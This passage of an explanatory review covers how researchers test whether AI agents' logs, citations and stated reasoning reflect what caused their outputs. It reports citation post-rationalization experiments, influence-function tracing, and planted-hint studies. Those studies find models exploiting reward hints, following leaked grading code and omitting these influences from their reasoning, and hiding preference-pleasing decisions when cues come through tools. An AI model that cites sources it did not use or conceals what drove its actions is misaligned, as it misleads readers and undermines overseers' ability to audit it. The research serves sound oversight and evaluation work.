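More detailed logging would not solve that problem. A step may receive ten passages and depend on only one, but the log records the same "use" edge for all ten. Wang and colleagues point out that no log, however detailed, can show which passages a step depended on. For agents that will be audited, they advise developers to log each step and no more, and to spend the rest of the budget on being able to rerun the agent with something changed and on careful human judgments of support.

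The problem is worse in agents than in ordinary software. A conventional program passes specific values from one function to the next, so a record of inputs narrows down the possible causes. An agent's model usually receives the whole conversation at every call, so almost every earlier item could have contributed to everything that follows, and the evidence view will show candidate links to most of the history.

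The record also leaves out training as a possible cause of the output, because it starts when the run does. If a model writes a fact it learned in training while a document containing the same fact is in its context, the log will look the same as if the model had copied the document. Logs are similarly limited for assigning blame, since a log can prove that the researcher agent sent the orchestrator a false note, but not that the report would have been right without it.

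A good record lets the airline test whether the policy clause affected the cancellation. The record must contain the exact context the agent had at that moment, including the parts it later summarized or deleted. An engineer can then remove the clause and run the step again, even months later, as long as the provider still offers the same version of the model. Each suspected cause needs at least one such rerun, so if the agent took many steps, someone has to decide which causes to test.

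## Do citations point to the documents the model used?

A log can confirm that a document was in the model's context, and a judge can confirm that it supports the claim that cites it. The model may still have got the claim from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, therefore call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

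- The document is one of those the system retrieved and put in the context.
- The document supports the claim, which is citation correctness.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital. When a user asks for the capital, the system retrieves document 1, which names Berlin as the capital, and document 2, which praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. The citation is correct but unfaithful if the model answers from memory and then cites document 1 because it agrees with the answer, which they call post-rationalization. The model could also post-rationalize incorrectly and cite document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin".

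A support check catches the nightlife citation, but it can't tell the other two cases apart because the model's output, including the citation number, is the same in both. Systems that write an answer first and search for citations afterward fail the third condition by design, while a model that cites as it writes may or may not meet it.

### Planted words in Command R+

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change what a faithful model cites if its answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Under Cohere's procedure, the model picks the documents to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with citations.

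The researchers took a cited phrase from each answer, typically about four tokens long, and appended it to an unrelated document. For example, Command R+ had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two documents. The researchers then gave it an article about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" added to the end of a quotation from the speech. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article as well as the original two documents.

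| Document that received the phrase | Trials | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Model cited the document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the share of doctored documents that Command R+ cited in the worst of three conditions, counting only the trials in which the phrase reappeared. It is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful. If the discarded trials were counted as ones in which the model did not cite the doctored document, the figure would be 39%.

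The researchers tested whether the doctored documents contained enough to answer the question, which would make citing them reasonable. When they gave the model only the doctored document, the phrase reappeared in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when they gave it the originally cited documents. So most of the doctored documents probably didn't contain the claim. The model's answers were also unstable, since it usually didn't repeat the phrase even when given the documents it had originally cited.

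### Four words about Heath Ledger

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with stricter rules on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence, the researchers took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to a passage that the sentence did not cite. Then they ran the model again and checked which passage the matching sentence cited. Because each sentence had only one citation, the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original one.

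One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that describes the role. Passage 4 was the plot summary of an old Batman cartoon and didn't mention Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the context.

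Khan and Bhuyan ran this test on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The citation moved for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text and its answers are longer. They can't say which of these differences explains the low rate. Because the rate varies so much between datasets, a figure from one dataset shouldn't be treated as a property of the model.

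### What the control changes

A model might cite the doctored passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore define the effect of planting as a difference:

effect = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted).

In the main test, the second term is zero by construction. Deleting the four planted words restores the original context exactly. Because the software always chose the most probable token, the model would then repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. The planted words therefore account for the whole 14.0%.

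In another version, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there. Because this changes two things at once, they also tested the replacement passage without the planted words. The models cited it for only 17 of 7,625 claims.

The control matters most when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The researchers chose passages that the answer cited, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate without the planted words is 100%. Planting the words lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points, to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, those rates would look like widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence the words came from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues had also counted by statement, so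 this problem doesn't explain their 55%.

The gap between 57% and 14% probably has more to do with the citation format than with differences between the models. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, and it cited about three of the five on average. It could therefore add the Nixon article without dropping a good citation, whereas Qwen had to replace a good citation with the bad one.

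### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia. Their experiment supports a narrower claim.

The experiment shows that the model's choice of citation follows surface wording, so a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from. It doesn't show that any particular original citation was unfaithful. When the model first answered the question about the Joker, it may well have taken the answer from the article about Ledger, in which case its original citation was faithful, even though the planted words drew the citation to a different document in the second run.

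A citation that doesn't change could still be unfaithful. The model could answer from memory and then choose a passage by its meaning, and four stray words wouldn't change that choice. The 14% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations.

Khan and Bhuyan also raise another possible explanation for the second run. Their prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the doctored passage did contain the planted words, so the model may have cited it to follow the instruction. That is hard to believe in the cartoon example, where the planted fragment breaks off before it names a role and the article about Ledger has the full answer. It is more plausible when the four planted words contain the whole fact, but nobody has checked by hand how often they do. The researchers also always put the words at the end of the passage, which may have affected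 what the model cited.

Evidence from inside one model also points to surface matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Copying internal results from one run into the other showed that the decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the parts involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. This suggests that citing and answering can run in parallel, but the study did not map how the model produces the answer, so it can't show how much the two processes overlap.

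### Changing the fact instead of the wording

A more direct test of the third condition is to alter the fact in the documents and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with numbers, mostly dates. They picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They took the false number in the new answer as a sign that the model had relied on the passages, and the original number as a sign that it had relied on memory.

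In one case, the researchers changed the year the Seljuk Empire began from 1037 to 1866 in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two passages for it. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this test attributed between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify to the model's memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims that followed the passages.

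The rates depend on how believable the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have used the passage when the date was right. The test can also miss answers that came from memory, since a model might answer from memory when the passages agree with it but follow the passages when they don't.

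The results also depended on small details of the editing. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Their results also complicate the Berlin example. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those 220. So a model that can produce a fact without a document may still use the document it is given.

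Abbas and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which takes less compute and checks whether claims are supported. It ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages about half the time, which is no better than chance. They call this failure structural, because a model answering from memory will cite something that agrees with it. That argument works for ordinary documents, but in this experiment the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a good support checker should have flagged them. The result is therefore at least as much evidence that the checker was weak as that the failure is structural.

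ContextCite, the removal method, also scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. If the model remembers 1037 and also reads it in several passages, deleting one passage hardly changes the probability of "1037", whichever source the model relied on. Removing a source and altering it test "use" in different ways, so they can give different results for the same citation.

A list of citations can also leave out documents that affected the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes one answer whose citations passed an audit. Yet removing any one of seven uncited documents noticeably changed the output, and one of the two cited documents had little effect when removed. This is a single example from a small model. The cutoff for "influential" also adapts to each question so that about half the documents normally pass, which makes the count of seven less informative than it seems.

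### Whether rewarding correct answers helps

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches a reference. An agent that learns to find better answers might also learn to rely on its documents and cite them properly. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the share of claims whose citation moved to the doctored passage.

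| Dataset | Shared base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted citations more loosely. They suggest the agents did not improve because the reward never depends on which passage an agent cites.

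The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it might have missed a large practical improvement, such as training cutting the rate on Natural Questions from 14% to 8%.

The setup may also have hidden an effect. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages. This kept the comparison fair, but the agents normally run their own searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it couldn't search again as it normally would. The study also had no model trained on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the data.

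Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. A model might then learn only to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found a similar problem when it rewarded models for sentences that their sources supported. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy its sources and write very little. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for containing the right answer fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The copied sentences presumably came from the sources, so a model can become more faithful while becoming less useful. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) keeps the reward for correct answers and adds others for faithful reasoning, which guards against that failure but doesn't test whether citations are faithful.

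### Evidence on larger models

None of these experiments used a current frontier model. The largest model tested, Command R+, dates from 2024. The tests that cover frontier models, such as the one by Onweller and colleagues, measure whether the cited page supports the claim. Planting words or changing dates requires only control over the documents, so researchers could run either test on a closed model. But changing dates may work less well on stronger models. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the false date but objected to it in about a quarter of cases, while the smaller models almost never objected.

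The closest evidence on large agents is about how they search, not how they cite. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models, including Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, the best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four tries. When the models could search, more than half of their queries came from their own reasoning rather than from anything they had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

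The agents' answers depended on what they read, even though these are conditions in which we would expect post-rationalization, where an agent already has an answer in mind and needs only a page that agrees. When the researchers removed all the supporting documents but left the search tool in place, average accuracy fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for agents without any tools. Agents that relied only on memory would have kept the higher score.

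How much an agent relies on memory rather than search also depends on the question. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on new questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days. An agent that gets one of these right almost certainly found the answer by searching, though it could still cite the wrong page.

### When a correct citation is enough

People who use citations to check claims can reply that a correct citation helps the reader however the model produced the claim. A faithful citation, one that points to a document the model used, can also mislead. When Abbas and colleagues changed the iPhone's release year to 1967 in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, the model wrote that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967, and cited those passages. The model had relied on its sources, but an answer from its memory would have served the reader better.

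The reply is convincing for a single claim that someone checks. It is weaker when the source changes, as with the airline agent that would ignore a tightened policy clause. If a hospital's assistant cites the hospital's guideline for a dose it learned in training, its citations will pass every audit, but the assistant may keep giving the old dose after the hospital lowers it, as Qwen did with 1037.

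A support check is also weaker when the sources disagree. If one retrieved study supports the answer the model would have given without searching and four contradict it, the model can cite only the one, and the citation will pass. A reader will assume that the answer reflects what the search found, but the model chose the study to fit the answer.

The reply also doesn't help readers who can't judge the source themselves. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are hard to follow and people may judge an answer by the reputation of its source. They suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Either option requires a way to detect when the model answered from memory. The best detector Abbas and colleagues tried compares the model's predictions with and without the documents. At most 45% of the claims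 it flagged had come from memory, so most of its warnings would have been wrong.

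## What can be cited when the answer comes from training data?

Wallat and colleagues suggest the label "model memory", which would be accurate but would give the reader no document to check. The hospital's assistant learned the old dose from some text, perhaps an earlier edition of the guideline. That text is the true source, but it isn't in the context. A context method should therefore give every document in the context a score near zero, while a model instructed to cite may still name one of them.

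Low scores don't prove that an answer came from memory, because irrelevant passages get them too. Trinh and colleagues tried using four context methods to detect memory. They trained models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them three passages from those texts mixed with three the models had never seen. Sorting the passages by score was right at most 52% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test is somewhat unfair, since a model can read a passage in its context even if it saw the same text in training, but a developer still can't use these scores to determine where an answer came from.

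### Estimating the effect of removing a training example

The direct test is to delete a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Testing every document this way takes a separate training run for each one. C4, a public collection of web text, has 365 million passages, and training a large model even once is expensive.

Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example *z* on an output *q* is

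I(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. The gradient ∇L(*z*) describes how the loss on *z* changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. H⁻¹ and ∇L(*z*) estimate how the parameters would shift if *z* had slightly less weight in training, and ∇L(*q*) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the output. A positive score means that removing *z* should make the output less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss would change.

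Suppose a model has one parameter, and training sets it to the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. If the loss is half the squared distance, H is 1, and the method predicts that removing the 9 will shift the parameter by (5 − 9)/3, to about 3.67. The true average of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is poor because 9 is a third of the data, but with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

The formula has worse problems with language models. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that it assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and that the usual fixes change what the formula estimates.

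The calculation is also enormous. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, 2026), and H has a row and a column for every parameter. Practical methods therefore approximate H, and many also compress the gradients. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, though they searched only a small part of the training data. *TRAK* (2023), another influence method, uses random projection to shrink each gradient to a short list of numbers.

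### Searching all the training data

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, then searched all 160 billion tokens of the dataset. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index still takes up 87 terabytes.

The TrackStar evaluation used 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and scored the top ten training passages retrieved for each fact in two ways. The first score is the share of facts for which at least one passage supports the answer. The second is how much the answer's probability rises when the finished model gets one more training step on each passage. The table compares TrackStar with two methods that don't use the model under study: BM25, which searches by keyword, and Gecko, which matches texts by meaning.

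| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

A reader who wants a citation should use the keyword search, while a developer who wants to know what shaped the model should use TrackStar. In one case, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. If so, the passage could be a cause of the answer, but it would be useless as a citation.

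Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to support the answer as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models. Their influence score may also miss the passages that originally taught the model the answer, because it ranks passages by how well they would teach the answer to the finished model.

### Repeated facts and partial matches

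Attribution methods that work in small tests can fail at full scale. When Chang and colleagues used TRAK to pick out supporting sentences from among about 300 wrong ones, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

Tracing an answer to its training documents is unreliable partly because many documents can teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so only the documents they wrote could have taught it the answers. When a single document taught each fact, the attribution method TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of those documents. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%. The 50-document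 case is more realistic because real training data repeats common facts many times.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to two design choices. Most methods average over every token in a document, although only a few tokens state the fact. The standard loss also hides those tokens once the model has learned them, because

∇L = (1 − *p*) ∇L′, where L′ = −log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

and *p* is the probability the model gives the token. As *p* approaches 1, the gradient of L vanishes. Switching to L′ and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100% in one test. The new loss also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and trained again, accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% under TRAK's original scoring.

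Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter check on small GPT-2-style models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that mention certain facts, and kept only the facts that the model learned with those sentences but not without them. Of the ten sentences that influence methods ranked highest for such a fact, at most 35% mentioned both halves of it, such as Paris and France. On Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%, and most of the other sentences there mentioned only one half. These may have helped the model too, so a low score doesn't mean that the method was wrong about the cause. The same methods did much better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% on one.

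Larger models may give better results, but the evidence is thin. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Heo and colleagues have since cut storage to under 16 kilobytes per example for models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they used fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than pretraining data. For models of that size, they checked their rankings against an uncompressed influence estimate, not against retraining.

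*MAGIC* (2025) computes the influence function exactly by working backward through the entire training run, and it predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that each output needs its own such calculation, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the results are valid only for some training recipes.

Some answers may have no single source document. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that some behavior comes from the combined statistics of many texts rather than from any one of them.

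### Finding matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds training documents that share exact wording with the output, but does not test whether those documents caused it. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per response (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

This is fast because the developers sort every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then find the longest match starting at any word of the response, like looking up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for a typical response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

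When the institute's OLMo model wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool highlighted the phrase and showed web pages containing it. A reader can open the original page and judge whether to trust it. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the first document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, so even the first document is often only partly relevant.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as citations for it. The model may have learned the Space Needle's history from a page that worded it differently, and a page with the same words can deny the claim. Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored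 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source.

### Teaching a model to name its training documents

A developer can also train a model to cite the training documents its answers come from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) attached identifiers to training documents so that the model could later cite those documents. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, using titles as identifiers. The software let the model cite only titles that exist.

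Adding titles to the documents barely helped. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the citations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right paper. Huang and colleagues then raised this to 32.6% by adding training questions that asked the model to recall facts from a given title, or to name the titles behind a given answer. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 23% on Wikipedia questions and 0% on questions about scientific papers and web pages.

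About two in three citations were still wrong on the scientific questions. The original collection also had only 390 million tokens, a tiny fraction of OLMo's training data. A correct title shows that the model has learned which title goes with a fact, but it may have learned the fact itself from another document, especially if the fact is well known.

### Why outsiders can rarely trace a commercial agent

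An airline that rents a commercial model can't run any of these methods on it. Influence functions require the model's weights and training data. OLMoTrace doesn't need the weights but does need the full training data, which companies often keep secret. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned their own models partly because the makers of public models don't disclose their training data.

The airline could search the web for the agent's wording, but a match wouldn't show that the model had trained on that page. Huang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. A summary might show that a provider used news sites, but not which article the model learned a particular rule from.

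The provider could run the search and share the results, but the customer would have to take them on trust. IBM's *Unreliable source attribution risk for AI* warns that such attributions rest on approximations and may be wrong.

### Saying that an answer came from memory

An agent that can't name its training source could still report, "I answered from memory, then found a guideline that gives the same dose." The record of the run can provide evidence for both parts of this report. If the agent wrote down the dose before anything in its context stated or implied it, the dose came from training. If it later opened the guideline, a judge can check whether the guideline agrees. The agent can then accurately cite the guideline as a later check, though citing it as the origin of the answer would be post-rationalization.

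The report is harder to verify when the guideline was already in the context. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tested whether a model's internal states show which source it used. They made some prompts that required a fact the model knew but the text omitted, and others that required a fact the text supplied but the model didn't know. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal states to tell the two cases apart. It scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

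Those cases were easy because only one source was available. When the researchers put the right answer into an unrelated passage as a decoy, the probe's score dropped to 0.72. When the model knew the answer and a relevant passage also gave it, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. Nobody has the correct labels for these cases, but the figure is consistent with the date-changing test by Abbas and colleagues, in which Qwen usually followed the passages even for facts it already knew. The probe must also be trained separately for each model and needs access to the model's internal states, so the airline couldn't use it on a closed model.

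An easy way to try to find out whether an answer came from a document or from training data is to ask the model. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes models that answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, then say where the answer came from. They say "context" when the document supports the answer and "knowledge" when the document is irrelevant. A model could produce the same pattern by checking whether the document mentions Paris, without any information about how it reached the answer. The study therefore altered internal states saved from the original answer before asking about the source. Changing the states linked to the source could also change which source supplied the answer, which suggests that these reports draw on more than a second reading of the document.

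*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains a model to report which outside information influenced its answer. The correct reports are determined by rerunning the model without that information. The skill carried over only partly to prompts with several competing pieces of information. The method shows only whether outside information influenced the answer, so it can't identify the training document behind an answer from memory.

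*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models identified where an item had come from almost perfectly when asked immediately, but their pattern of errors changed after a delay within a conversation. An agent that takes a hundred steps should therefore record a claim's origin when it writes the claim, rather than try to recall it for the final report.

None of these studies tests whether an agent can correctly report both that a claim came from memory and which document it checked afterward. A test would have to score the two parts separately, because an agent could find a good guideline and still be wrong about where it got the dose.

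## Do stated reasons name what moved the model?

Checking an agent's stated reason for an action requires knowing what actually caused the action. If the airline agent says it cancelled because the passenger confirmed, the log contains the passenger's "yes" whether or not it caused the cancellation. Researchers therefore plant a known influence and check whether the model mentions it in its stated reason.

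### The planted-hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure step by step. A model answers a multiple-choice question, and the software saves the answer and the chain of thought. The model then gets the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint counts as having influenced the model. For those cases only, a judge reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The result is

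disclosure rate = (influenced runs that acknowledge the hint) / (all influenced runs).

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or they attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), their reasoning did not mention the influence.

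Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six hints:

- The user says which answer they think is right.
- An earlier turn of the conversation shows the model already choosing an option.
- A black square marks an option in ten example questions and in the real one.
- A metadata tag lists an answer.
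- A piece of grading code accepts only one letter.
- A note says that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system and gives the answer.

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

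### Higher rates on open models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and more explicit hints. The table gives the results for the five text hints.

| What the hint tells the model | Influenced runs | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
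| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They disclosed rule-breaking more often than social pressure. Larger models did not acknowledge the hint clearly more often than smaller ones.

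DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a different judge may all have contributed. The choice of judge clearly affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4, which produced the table's figures, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint and put disclosure of the professor hint at 53.9%. A second procedure, which first searched for keywords, put it at 97.3%. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that a disclosure rate is therefore not an objective property of a model.

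Most users never see the chain of thought, so they learn about the hint only if the final answer mentions it. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing what they had recognized. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so they may have left out the hint simply because the reply was short.

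### Results on current models

In its reports on its 2025 models, Anthropic said that these tests no longer worked because newer models had mostly stopped following the hints. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work done at Redwood Research, disputes this. It covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, several GPT-5.6 models and four Gemini models, and all of them still followed wrong hints some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped deferring to the user's opinion, but it followed the black-square hint on 24% of eligible questions and followed the leaked grading code more often than any other hint.

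All 30 models disclosed a hint less often when it pointed to the right answer, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. Part of that gap is an artifact, because correct hints could appear only on questions the model had first got wrong, and on about 41% of these it got the right answer at least once in five tries without a hint. In such cases the hint may have had no effect, and leaving it out would be accurate. Dropping those questions reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap is a problem for audits because an agent is less likely to mention hidden influences when they lead to acceptable actions, and auditors are unlikely to check those actions.

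The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, while the older GPT-5 mentioned them fairly often. But OpenAI and Google release only a summary of their models' reasoning, as does Anthropic for its newest models. A summary may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned, so the rates at which these models mention hints are not comparable with those for open models.

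The post also fails to reproduce the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 when Claude Opus 4.8 is the judge, because R1 then looks far more faithful. With the older Claude 3 Opus as judge, the rate is close to the published one. In one case that shows why the judges differ, R1 had to pick the odd one out of four options and went back and forth between two of them at length. It found an argument for the one the user had suggested, noted that the user thought so too, and chose it. Opus 4.8 concluded that the user's opinion had broken a tie, while Claude 3 Opus concluded that the argument had decided the choice. Both readings are reasonable, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

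Whether a hint moved the answer is also a matter of degree. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) ran three small models hundreds of times per question, with and without a hint. On average, a given source raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same amount regardless of the starting probability, unless the model was already nearly certain. "My dog thinks the answer is C" worked about as well as "my friend". As a hypothetical example, a shift of 1 in log-odds would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 73%. Most of the runs that gave this answer would have given it without the hint, and we couldn't check whether any single chain of thought was right about the hint's effect.

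### When the cue arrives through a tool

Exam questions with hints differ greatly from the work of agents, which get most of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how information reaches the model. In one scenario, a user asks for advice on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The model also sees evidence of the user's politics, such as Slack messages or browsing history. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result.

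On all 15 open-weight models, when an answer matched the user's preference, the reasoning before it was less likely to include an explicit decision to suit the user if evidence of that preference came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Such decisions also appeared less often when the models had to infer the preference from raw messages than when a summary made it explicit. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool and non-tool evidence.

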